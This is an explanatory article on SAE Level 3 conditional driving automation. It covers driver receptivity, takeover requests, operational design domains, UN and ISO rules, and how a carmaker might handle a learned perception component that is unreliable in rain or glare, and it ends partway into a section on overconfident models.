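# SAE Level 3 driving automation: driver monitoring and takeover when a learned component is unreliable in some conditions

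## What Level 3 asks of the car and of the driver

In SAE Level 3, or conditional driving automation, the system does all of the driving within stated limits while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. That person may look away from the road. When the system reaches a limit, it signals the person, who must resume driving shortly afterwards. Several carmakers have developed Level 3 features for congested highways, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association.

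Level 3 is part of a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), defined in SAE International's *J3016* (2021). SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the scale for use in law, the media and public debate as well as engineering. It prepared the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* includes many of the key definitions from the ISO version.

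Level 3 depends on the system detecting its own limits, which is harder when part of the system is a *learned component*, one that gets its behaviour from data. To build an object detector, for example, engineers feed a neural network a large number of labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a lorry from a bridge. Other learned components predict where nearby vehicles will go next. Their performance depends heavily on how well the training data cover the conditions the car later meets, so a detector can be very good in daylight and clearly worse in heavy spray or against a low sun. Its output may look much the same in either case. A manufacturer that knows of such a weakness has to decide how the car should handle it and what can reasonably be left to a driver who is reading her email.

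### One trip on a motorway

A commuter's car has a Level 3 traffic-jam feature, a type that SAE and ISO use as an example. She drives by hand from her house to the motorway, performing the *dynamic driving task* herself: she steers, accelerates and brakes, watches for objects and events, prepares and carries out responses to them, plans manoeuvres such as lane changes, and makes the car conspicuous with its lights, indicators and horn. Choosing the destination and deciding when to set off are not part of the task. A Level 3 system has to perform the whole task by itself, including watching for objects and events.

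When traffic thickens on the motorway, the feature becomes available because the car is now inside the feature's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to drive. This feature's ODD is dense traffic on a motorway with fully controlled access. An ODD can also include a top speed or limits on weather and light. The commuter switches the feature on and, if the manufacturer allows it, turns to her phone.

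Twenty minutes later the jam clears. The ODD requires dense traffic, so the system issues a *takeover request* (SAE's term is "request to intervene", and the term in UN Regulation No. 157 is "transition demand"). SAE and ISO expect a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and in that time she puts the phone down, looks up and takes the wheel.

If the driver does not take over when asked, the car has to act on its own, usually by making a controlled stop. This is commonly called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. SAE uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state, and at Level 3 it expects the driver to reach that state when she judges a stop necessary. Some Level 3 features can reach it unaided in favourable circumstances, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder alongside. If the driver fails to respond for a prolonged time, a *failure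 mitigation strategy* can bring the car to a controlled stop in its own path. SAE treats that strategy as a function of the vehicle, separate from the driving system. Stopping in a live motorway lane is better than leaving the car moving with nobody in control, but a vehicle behind could still hit it.

Suppose the same commuter is in the same jam, but with a low winter sun ahead and an object detector that is weak in glare. When automated driving cannot simply continue, a response has to follow, which SAE and ISO call the *fallback*. They recognise two occasions for it: the car leaves its ODD, or a system failure affects the driving. If the manufacturer excluded strong glare from the ODD and the car can measure glare, the commuter gets a takeover request, as she did when the jam cleared.

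If the manufacturer left glare inside the ODD, whether the car must issue a takeover request depends on whether the weakness counts as a system failure. The definition in the text at iTeh Standards requires a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. A detector that misses a stationary van in glare has arguably not malfunctioned, since it is working as trained. Some doubt remains because SAE and ISO exclude temporary lapses caused by inherent design limits only for Levels 1 and 2. Either way, if nothing on board detects the problem, the car issues no request and the commuter keeps reading. An error that the system does not detect, and for which it issues no request, is a *silent failure*.

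### Levels 2, 3 and 4 side by side

The neighbouring levels divide the same work differently.

| | Level 2 (partial automation) | Level 3 (conditional automation) | Level 4 (high automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, the whole time | The system | The system |
| Who notices a limit | The driver, though the feature may also warn | The system; the driver notices an evident vehicle failure | The system |
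| Who acts when something fails | The driver, at once | The driver, after a request or an evident failure; some cars can stop themselves in some cases | The system, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

The levels differ in how the system responds when a sensor fails. In an example from SAE and ISO, a Level 1 lane-keeping function that loses one of its cameras displays a message and switches off at the same moment. This is tolerable because the driver is already watching the road and only has to take back the steering. A Level 2 driver is also watching the road, but has to take back both steering and speed. At Level 3, an abrupt switch-off would leave nobody driving, so in the standard's example of a radar failure, the system issues a takeover request, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds. After a comparable failure, a Level 4 shuttle in a city centre turns on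 its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help.

Level 3 differs from Level 4 only in that the manufacturer may depend on a person in the car to take over. At Level 4, the manufacturer may still let a person take over when this is safe, or may block it to reduce the risk of a crash. A car that can stop itself safely on some stretches of road but not on others is still Level 3, because someone has to take the wheel on the others. *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (Butcher, 2021) reports that SAE's 2021 edition clarified the driver's role and the possibility of some automated fallback at Level 3.

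The line between Levels 2 and 3 is sharper still. Carmakers advertise "Level 2-plus", but the chair of the SAE committee rejected the term in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021): "There are no in-betweens!" Either the person in the seat is driving, with support, or the system is. This matters more than any other feature of the scale when a learned component is weak. At Level 2, a person is supposed to be watching when the detector misses something. Level 3 removes that check but still needs a person to take over when the system can't continue.

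### Monitoring and being receptive

A Level 3 driver does not have to keep watch, but SAE still expects the driver to be *receptive*. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, adopts the standard's definition, which requires the driver to be receptive to the system's requests and to failures in other vehicle systems that affect the driving, and to respond appropriately.

Monitoring means watching the road and the feature to spot trouble before it arrives, while receptivity means being able to turn one's attention to a signal when it comes. Someone who is cooking will hear the telephone ring without watching it, but someone asleep upstairs may not. Level 3 requires the driver to be receptive but not to monitor, so she can read a message and still fill her role. If she dozes off or climbs into the back seat, she is no longer receptive, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. SAE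 calls her the *fallback-ready user* because, strictly speaking, someone who is not driving is not a driver.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, describes the driver's intended role in the same way as the standard. According to the Alliance, a driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the feature while it is engaged, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving. Some designs may permit texting, reading or watching a video. The Alliance's members want to sell these features, and its leaflet lists relief from fatigue and stress among the likely benefits, so it is not a neutral source on whether people can manage this role.

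A receptive driver can respond only to problems that produce a noticeable signal. When the detector misses a pedestrian, or the prediction software wrongly expects a merging car to stay in its lane, the car gives no alert, and a driver who is receptive in SAE's sense will notice nothing. Holding the driver responsible for such errors would in effect require them to monitor the driving, and the feature would then be a Level 2 feature mislabeled as Level 3.

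Receptivity also does not guarantee a good takeover. A driver who hears the request and looks up at once has so far met the definition, but she may not know what is in the lane to her left. The standard requires an appropriate response but does not specify how a car should establish beforehand that its driver can give one.

### The two events that oblige the driver to act

Ordinarily, the feature issues a takeover request. It may do so because the ODD is ending, as when the jam clears, because of a fault such as the dead radar, or because of a situation it cannot handle. In one of the standard's examples, a traffic-jam feature encounters a crash scene and issues a request, and the driver steers around the wreckage. Once she has taken over, she decides whether to drive on or stop.

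The other event is an evident vehicle failure that comes without a request to take over. SAE and ISO use the example of a tyre that bursts while a Level 3 system is driving. The driver feels the car handling very badly and takes over in response. The system is allowed to give no warning because SAE separates the driving system from the other vehicle systems, even where they share hardware, and a Level 3 system need not be able to recognise every mechanical fault in the rest of the car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these situations rare and says they distinguish Level 3 from Levels 4 and 5, where the system has to handle them alone.

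The driver's duty covers only evident failures, which limits how much it helps when a learned component is unreliable. A driver can feel a burst tyre through the seat and steering wheel, but she can't tell that a detector has become less accurate in spray until the car does something strange. Only a takeover request covers that case, and the car can issue one only if it detects the spray or the drop in accuracy.

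A driver may also intervene without being prompted, for example if she glances up and dislikes what she sees. The definition in Standardland's *Level 3 ADS* allows for intervention after a request, after a relevant failure or for "other reasons", and manufacturers are designing Level 3 features so that the driver can override them at any time. SAE's definition makes unprompted intervention optional, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it in its safety argument.

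### What the label "Level 3" proves

SAE assigns levels to features, so the same car may have cruise control at Level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at Level 3, and its level at any moment depends on which is engaged. The level also depends on the roles the design gives the human and the system, regardless of what they actually do. In the standard's own illustration, a driver who ignores the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver, though she is neglecting it. By the same logic, a commuter asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 feature is engaged still has the role of fallback-ready user, and the feature is still Level 3. The label therefore describes what the manufacturer expects of the driver and is not evidence that she is awake or that the system will detect glare.

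J3016 creates no legal duty either. SAE describes its use as entirely voluntary, and the previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), explicitly states that it imposes no requirements on driving systems. According to an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee aims to keep J3016 at a high "Constitution" level and let other SAE groups write more specific definitions that agree with it. Kim (2026) points out that SAE wrote the taxonomy in language meant only for experts, but the media and the wider public use it too. A buyer may well think "Level 3" means that the car has been certified.

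The definitions may soon change. SAE last revised them on 30 April 2021, according to its catalogue entry, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Work on a successor to the joint ISO text began on 8 August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. SAE's side also seems well advanced. A UN working group plans to discuss "SAE J3016-2026" in The Hague in December 2026, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The agenda does not show whether SAE has published that edition or whether it affects Level 3.

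### The documents that bind

The rules that bind manufacturers come mainly from vehicle approval. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, covers Level 3 driving and has been in force since January 2021. Macau Business reported in *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* that the UN had later extended it to heavy vehicles, with the extension due to take effect in June 2022.

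Broader requirements for automated driving systems will follow. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, in identical form under two treaties. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, there were two votes because the treaties have different members and different effects. Parties to a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. More than half of its 62 parties took part, and they voted unanimously. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the same requirements as a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The new regulation's title refers to "Automated Driving Systems", a term SAE uses for Level 3 and above, although press coverage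 describes the rules as being for fully autonomous vehicles.

The text is draft UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement, and the forum's vote did not bring it into force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it takes effect on the day of adoption. That fits the January 2027 forecast a UN official gave AFP. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the wait as "roughly one month", but the treaty notification is the better authority.

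Countries also set their own product rules. China has made its safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems mandatory from 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The rules that matter most to the commuter are in national traffic law, which determines whether she may look at her phone at all.

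## Choosing a response to a known weakness

Carmakers usually find out that a learned component is weak in some conditions before their customers do. For example, engineers test the object detector or path predictor on recorded drives, find that it performs worse in heavy rain, and improve it as far as time and data allow. Some weakness will remain, and the company has to decide how the car should behave in those conditions. That decision affects the ODD and the number of takeover requests, and it can determine whether the feature is Level 3.

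### Finding the weakness and stating it

The main standard for this work is ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed radar. In ISO 21448, a *functional insufficiency* is a shortcoming in the system's specification or technical performance, and a *triggering condition* is whatever in a driving scenario causes that shortcoming to lead to hazardous behaviour. In the commuter's traffic jam with the low sun, the insufficiency is the detector's poor performance on washed-out images, and the triggering condition is the glare.

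SAE's definitions leave it unclear whether a detector that misses a van in glare has suffered a "system failure", but a manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 has to deal with the missed van even though the detector worked exactly as trained. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them, and the aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Searching and testing turn unknown hazards into known ones, which the manufacturer can address by improving the system, restricting what it does, or handing authority to the driver.

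If the predictor is poor in rain, engineers need to know what goes wrong, how often, and above what measurable amount of rain before they can choose a response. Because the predictor is learned, they can't find this out by reading its code. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts the older standards to AI components. Much of it concerns data: which conditions the datasets have to cover, whether the labels are right, and what evidence supports the claim that the component is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

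A weakness shows up when engineers split test results by weather, light and road type. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) reports that when effects such as fog, snow and blur were digitally added to test images, standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance in the bad cases. The figures show that a good average can hide a very poor result in one condition. They can't be used to estimate how a current car performs, because the detectors are old and artificial snow on a single camera image is a crude substitute for a storm met by a car with several kinds of sensor.

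### Cut-ins in the dry and in the rain

An invented example shows what the split adds. Suppose a Level 3 motorway feature has a predictor that should recognise when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. It misses 0.1% of cut-ins in dry weather and 2% in heavy rain. The car meets five cut-ins an hour, and it rains heavily in 3% of hours. (For simplicity, all the other hours are dry.)

| Per 1,000 hours | Dry | Heavy rain |
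|---|---|---|
| Hours | 970 | 30 |
| Cut-ins | 4,850 | 150 |
| Share missed | 0.1% | 2% |
| Misses | 4.85 | 3.0 |

The predictor misses one cut-in every 200 hours in dry conditions and one every ten hours in heavy rain. Heavy rain takes up 3% of the time but accounts for 38% of the misses. The overall miss rate is about 0.16%, which looks close to the dry rate and would not cause concern on its own.

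After a miss, the detector may still pick up the other car as it crosses the lane marking, and braking may then be enough to prevent a crash. But late reactions are most common in rain, which also makes them more dangerous by lengthening the braking distance.

The miss rate in rain is also much harder to establish than it appears from the table. Three misses in 150 cut-ins give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 6% for the true rate. That is enough to show that the predictor is worse in rain, but not how much worse. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 cut-ins in rain, or about 20,000 hours of ordinary driving. Separate estimates for rain at night and rain on bends would take far more. Developers therefore seek out bad weather or simulate it. If they simulate it, they also need evidence that the predictor responds to simulated rain as it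 would to real rain.

### Four responses

With the weakness stated, the manufacturer has four main ways to handle heavy rain.

| Response | Main cost | What it asks of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude heavy rain from the ODD | 30 of the 1,000 automated hours | To drive in heavy rain |
| Keep driving, slower or with larger gaps | Journey time, and the evidence that this is safe enough | Nothing new |
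| Request a takeover as the rain approaches | A handover for each shower, and some for showers that never arrive | To put her things away and take the wheel |
| Offer only supervised Level 2 in the rain | The freedom to look away | To watch the road all the time |

Excluding the condition is the simplest response to state and defend, and carmakers have put weather limits of this kind on Level 3 cars sold so far. If it is already pouring when the commuter joins the motorway, the feature won't switch on, and she loses only a convenience she paid for. The exclusion prevents all three rainy misses only if the car always detects heavy rain. That is the job of a *runtime monitor*, a check that runs while the car is driving. If the monitor detects heavy rain in 27 of the 30 hours, the feature keeps driving for the other three and the expected misses are 0.3. The 27 excluded hours still carry some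 risk, because a human now drives them and people also misjudge cut-ins in the rain.

If rain is excluded from the system's operating conditions, the car must request a takeover when rain interrupts a trip, and the manufacturer must choose how early it does so. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a rain front two kilometres away will reach it in 72 seconds, and it can use that time to hand over control if a weather service or the cars ahead report the front. If the car relies on its own rain sensor, it will already be in the condition where its predictor is weak, and it must keep driving there while the driver prepares to take over.

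Handovers carry their own risk, which the example lets us roughly compare with the risk of missed cut-ins. If each shower lasts 20 minutes, 30 hours of heavy rain means 90 showers, so the driver takes over 90 times to avoid three missed cut-ins. If a botched takeover is exactly as harmful as a missed cut-in, handing over reduces harm only when fewer than one takeover in 30 goes wrong. If the system requests takeovers early and a third of the requests are for rain that never arrives, the driver takes over 135 times and the break-even rate falls to one in 45. With one-hour showers and no false requests, it rises to one in ten. A feature that hands over in every shower may therefore be worse than one that carries on, and a manufacturer can't tell whether its own feature is worse without knowing how well drivers take over.

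Continuing at a lower speed is the only response that leaves the driver free to keep reading through the shower. It doesn't improve the predictor, so the car misses as many cut-ins per hour as before and relies on having more room and less speed when it does. Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. From 100 km/h it stops in about 48 metres in the dry and 77 in the wet. Slowing to 80 km/h brings the wet distance back to 49 metres. The 20 km/h reduction therefore only makes up for the wet road and leaves no extra margin for the predictor's misses.

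Larger gaps have a similar drawback. They give the car more time to respond to the vehicle it is following, but other drivers are more likely to cut in. If a longer gap raises the number of cut-ins from five an hour to seven, the expected misses over 30 hours of rain rise from 3.0 to 4.2. Each miss may be less severe, because the other car has more space to move into. A manufacturer would have to show that the reduced severity outweighs the extra misses.

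The coming UN rules would put that burden of proof on the manufacturer. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a legal summary, reports that Regulation No. 185 requires evidence from across the system's ODD that it is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer that keeps heavy rain in the ODD therefore has to show that the system drives acceptably in those conditions, and a good yearly average shouldn't be enough. Careful drivers also slow down in the rain, so the comparison already includes some slowing. Mondaq also lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the requirements, so a predictor that is weak in rain couldn't improve by retraining itself on customers' roads, and the manufacturer would have to update it.

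### Handing the rain to a supervised system

The remaining response is to switch to Level 2 in the rain. The predictor still misses three cut-ins in 30 hours, but now the driver is supposed to catch them.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver control assistance systems, which it equates with SAE Level 2. Because the driver is still watching the road, the regulation allows gaps that would be hard to accept at Level 3. The system only has to "aim to" detect its own boundaries. If it can't detect one, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe to operate.

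In return, the car has to check that the driver is really supervising. It monitors whether her hands are on the wheel and where she is looking, using her gaze and, where that fails or works more slowly, the position of her head. A look at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road. If she looks away and back, her eyes have to rest on a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds, and longer if the situation calls for it, before the system treats her as attentive again. Above 10 km/h, the limits in the original text add up to this timetable:

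| Latest time for each step | Eyes away from the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First visible request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Alert to take direct control | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip to a later step. If the car has to start such a stop more than once, it must be able to block the feature for the rest of the trip. These rules are much stricter than the older steering rules in UN Regulation No. 79, which allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before the first warning and for a minute before the steering assistance switched off.

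Even a five-second limit on looking away is too long for the missed cut-in, which needs a response within a second or two. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time before it has to prompt the driver to look up. Monitoring limits how long the driver can ignore the road but doesn't ensure that she is looking when she is needed. She may also be looking at the road while thinking about something else, which UNECE concedes current monitoring can't directly assess.

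Research on Level 2 drivers gives more reason for doubt. In a review for the UK Department for Transport, *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) concluded that drivers are less attentive with combined steering and speed assistance than when driving manually, and less attentive still when they may take their hands off the wheel. They suggest that steering keeps drivers engaged, and that drivers who only watch an uneventful road get bored and look for something else to do. The hands-off findings come from North America, and they note that British drivers are generally less inclined to do other things at the wheel, so the effect may be smaller in the UK. They also found the reliability of current driver monitoring "somewhat in doubt".

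In the example, the predictor makes one error in ten hours of rain, so a driver could supervise it through a rainy winter and see only a few. That is about the worst rate for human supervision, because the errors are too rare to keep the driver alert but still frequent enough that the manufacturer can't ignore them.

The change of mode adds its own problem, because the commuter must now stop reading even though the car feels the same and still steers itself. Drivers can know which mode is on and still fail to behave accordingly. Regulation No. 171 requires the status display for assisted driving to be clearly different from that of any automated system in the same car, and it requires the driver to switch the assistance on by a deliberate action. On a plain reading, a Level 3 feature therefore shouldn't just change to Level 2 when rain starts. It is safer for the car to issue a takeover request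 and for the driver to take the wheel before she decides whether to switch on the assistance.

The two levels are also becoming harder for drivers to tell apart. The United Nations (2025) confirmed that amendments to Regulation No. 171 became binding on 26 September 2025, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), they allow systems that skip the hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves. A further set of amendments went forward for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the working party's report on that draft. In it, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that extending hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assisted systems too close to automated ones. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group didn't really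 answer the question, replying that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety deficiencies.

Like Norway, but from the user's perspective, Kim and colleagues argue that a hands-off Level 2 car may be even harder to tell from a Level 3 one. They cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, calls prolonged monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". This is advocacy, but the review for the Department for Transport raises a similar concern about drivers' attention.

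### "Level 3, but watch closely in rain"

A manufacturer might hope to avoid the choice by keeping heavy rain in the ODD, leaving the Level 3 feature on, and telling the driver in the manual to watch closely in such rain. The driver would keep the feature, the company would avoid 90 handovers, and someone would be watching when the predictor makes an error.

Relying on the driver to spot cut-ins that the predictor misses in the rain contradicts the definition of Level 3. The driver is then doing part of the system's job, so in the rain the feature is Level 2, however it is marketed. The introduction to UNECE Regulation No. 171 makes the same distinction. It says that only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can manage everything reasonably expected within its ODD "without further input from the driver".

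The mislabelled feature would also be worse than a correctly labelled Level 2 one. Regulation No. 171 requires a Level 2 car to monitor the driver's eyes and hands and warn her within seconds if she stops paying attention. A Level 3 car doesn't need to do this, because its driver is allowed to look away. The company would therefore be relying on her to watch the road without the equipment to check that she does.

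"Watch closely" might only mean that the driver should sit up, put the laptop away and be ready for a request. That is compatible with Level 3, since SAE already expects her to be receptive. The safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the car is safe enough, shows whether the company is relying on her for more than that. If the company counts all three rainy misses against the system and still finds the risk acceptable, any extra attention from her is a bonus. If the risk is acceptable only on the assumption that she will catch two of the three, the company is relying on her to supervise the system, which is a Level 2 task.

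### The case against the definition

Inagaki and Sheridan argued in 2019 that the problem was the definition of Level 3 itself, which they considered incomplete in the 2016 edition of J3016. Under that edition, the system would switch off an appropriate time after a takeover request, and they asked what happens if the driver hasn't responded by then. Kim and colleagues list their work among the attempts to fix the scale.

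The argument compares the expected values of two systems. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if she does, *b* the benefit if the car handles the situation itself, and *c* the harm from a car that nobody is controlling. A system that switches off when the time is up has an expected value of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. A system that keeps control until she takes over, and otherwise tries to reach a safe state, has an expected value of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). Since *b* and *c* are positive, keeping control is better whenever the driver might not respond in time.

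They also considered a system that switches off on time but lets the driver refuse, in which case the car keeps control. If she refuses with probability *v*, this option is worth *v*(*b* + *c*) more than a plain switch-off. It helps a driver who looks up, sees that she can't handle the situation and refuses, but not one who is asleep. A system that switches off almost immediately ranked last.

The mathematics is hard to fault, partly because it is brief. It assumes that the driver is equally likely to respond under the first two designs, which may not hold if people learn that the car will cope without them. The 2021 edition of J3016 moved some way towards the conclusion by allowing for Level 3 features that can stop the car unaided. But Inagaki and Sheridan wanted either a definition of Level 3 that requires the car to keep control after an unanswered request, or a separate level for cars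 that do.

Even if they are right, this doesn't justify telling the driver to "watch closely in rain". Their fix gives the car more to do after a takeover request but doesn't change the driver's duties before one. If the car misses a cut-in, it issues no request, so the sum doesn't apply. When the weakness does lead to a request, it also lowers *b*, because the car relies on the same weak predictor if it has to stop itself in heavy rain.

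That affects another of their results. If the car slows down as it issues the takeover request, the driver has more time, and her chance of taking over rises from *p* to *p*′. For a car that keeps control until she responds, the expected value changes by (*p*′ − *p*)(*a* − *b*). Slowing down helps if the driver would handle the situation better than the car, and in this simple version it does harm if she would handle it worse. In heavy rain, a driver who is awake would probably do better than a car with a poor predictor. A lower speed also makes any crash less severe, which the formula leaves out, so combining a takeover request with some early braking looks like a sensible default.

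### Keeping the driver aware without making her watch

A different criticism is that SAE requires the driver to be ready but doesn't say what readiness consists of or how to achieve it. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, asked 15 specialists from universities, research centres and vehicle manufacturers about this problem. The experts thought that the person in the seat should stay in the same physical and sensory state as an ordinary driver, which would rule out reclining or wearing anything that blocks sound. Only her mental state would then need managing, meaning whether she is thinking clearly, alert enough and motivated to respond.

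They also recommended that the driver's other activities run only on the car's own entertainment system, so that the car can restrict or interrupt them when the situation changes. That would help the commuter, because the car could pause her film when heavy rain begins and tell her why. It couldn't interrupt a book or her own phone. Fifteen interviews give a good picture of what specialists think, but they aren't evidence that interrupting a film reduces crashes.

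Some experimental evidence suggests that the way drivers watch videos affects how aware they are of their surroundings. CARRS-Q's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a factsheet from an Australian road-safety research centre, describes a simulator study in which 46 people watched videos during automated driving. Looking down at the video was associated with fewer spontaneous glances at the road and less awareness of the surroundings. People who interrupted their viewing more often were more likely to know what was around them when asked to take over. The position of the screen may therefore help drivers stay aware in ways that a warning in the manual can't, without requiring them to supervise.

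A further step is to show the driver how certain the system is. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compared several such displays for Level 3 users busy with an everyday activity, examining where they looked and how usable they found each design. The reasoning is that an uncertain system is more likely to fail or reach a limit, so the driver benefits from knowing. But if the display shows "uncertain" through half an hour of rain, the driver has to decide for herself whether she may keep reading. Many drivers would start watching the road, which is fine as a voluntary precaution as long as the manufacturer hasn't relied on it.

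Gerber and colleagues' recommendations are compatible with Level 3 on the same condition. The car can pause the film, slow down and let the commuter look around, and she will probably respond better to any takeover request. The system is still responsible for the three missed cut-ins. If three is too many, the manufacturer has to improve the predictor, make the misses harmless or stop offering Level 3 in heavy rain.

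## Detecting that the system is leaving its reliable conditions

The car has to detect heavy rain whether the carmaker designs the system to exclude it, slow down in it or hand over to the driver before it. Some runtime monitors measure the conditions around the car and compare them with limits that engineers set before sale. Others check for signs that the learned component's outputs have become unreliable. A car needs both kinds because the component can remain reliable in rain and sometimes fails on a dry road.

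### Measuring the conditions

Engineers first turn the ODD into quantities that the car can measure. "No heavy rain" might become a rainfall rate, a wiper speed, or a drop in the distance at which a lidar (a laser scanner) still gets reflections. For example, a European Commission draft annex for rules on automated vehicles (2021) has entries for maximum wind speed, minimum and maximum brightness and sun intensity, and the temperatures that allow full-speed operation.

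On the road, the monitor reads the sensors many times a second, smooths the readings so that one splash from a lorry isn't mistaken for heavy rain, and compares the result with the limit. Engineers can set a stricter limit for switching the feature on than for leaving it on, because with a single limit the feature would switch on and off repeatedly in drizzle near that limit.

| What the car measures | What this catches | What it misses | How early it warns |
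|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and spray at the car | Rain further along the road | No warning, unless a weather service or other cars report the rain |
| Light | Darkness, low sun, tunnel mouths | Reflections off a wet road or a tanker | Minutes for low sun on a mapped road, otherwise none |
| Sensor blockage | Mud, ice, a knocked sensor | A weakened sensor on an empty road | Minutes if dirt builds up slowly, none for a lump of slush |
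| Position on the map | The end of the motorway, known roadworks | Roadworks that opened this morning | Kilometres |
| Speed | Driving too fast for the current detection range | Errors in the estimate of that range | At once, and the car can correct it by itself |

Low sun is unusually easy to predict. The car has the date, the time, its position and the direction of the road ahead, so it can calculate whether the next long bend will point its camera at the sun. The calculation doesn't account for cloud, so some warnings based on it will be false.

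Blockage is harder to detect, because a radar receives no echoes whether it is blocked or the road is empty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the Level 3 lane-keeping rule, requires continuous self-checks and gives an example that avoids this problem. In that example, the check is incomplete until the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the sensor's declared range since the car started.

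The same regulation distinguishes the top speed the manufacturer declares for optimum conditions from the top speed the system selects for the current weather and sensor performance. Suppose that in fog the car reliably detects a stationary vehicle only within 60 metres. If the system needs half a second to react and the wet road allows braking at 5 metres per second squared, it should limit the car to about 80 km/h, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 60 metres.

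All these checks test the conditions and do not directly test the predictor. If engineers set the rain limit too high, the monitor will work as designed, but the predictor will still fail in rain below the limit. The checks can also miss combinations of conditions. Light rain, a low sun and spray from a lorry may each stay within their limits but together make the camera's images unusable.

### Limits the car can foresee

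Regulation No. 157 treats limits known in advance differently from those that arise during the drive. For a *planned event*, such as the motorway exit on the commuter's route, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if she never responds. The car may not start its minimal risk manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request, and should then normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, the system must therefore issue the request at least about 375 metres before the exit.

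In the United Nations text, an *unplanned event* is one that is unknown in advance but assumed to be very likely, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue the takeover request when it detects such an event. Because the obligation starts at detection, a slow monitor delays the request without breaching this clause, although another clause requires enough time for a safe handover.

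The regulation lists bad weather as an unplanned event, which suits a sudden cloudburst better than fog forecast the evening before. A manufacturer that has the forecast can treat the fog as a planned event and have the system hand over well before reaching it, but the definitions don't clearly require this. French traffic law goes a little further. DGITM (2022), the French transport directorate, quotes it as also requiring the system to request a takeover when it anticipates that its conditions of use will probably no longer hold. This requirement applies only to changes the system does anticipate, which are very few if the car has no weather feed.

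A notice that only tells the driver to prepare would make a wrong forecast less of a nuisance. In September 2026, Canada, three European countries and ETSC proposed clarifying the UN's new rules so that such a notice wouldn't count as the start of the handover, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The car could then warn of forecast fog early and make the formal request only when there is actually fog ahead.

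### How a model can be confident and wrong

A learned component's confidence does not always fall when its accuracy does, partly because of how a network produces a probability. This makes the component harder to monitor.

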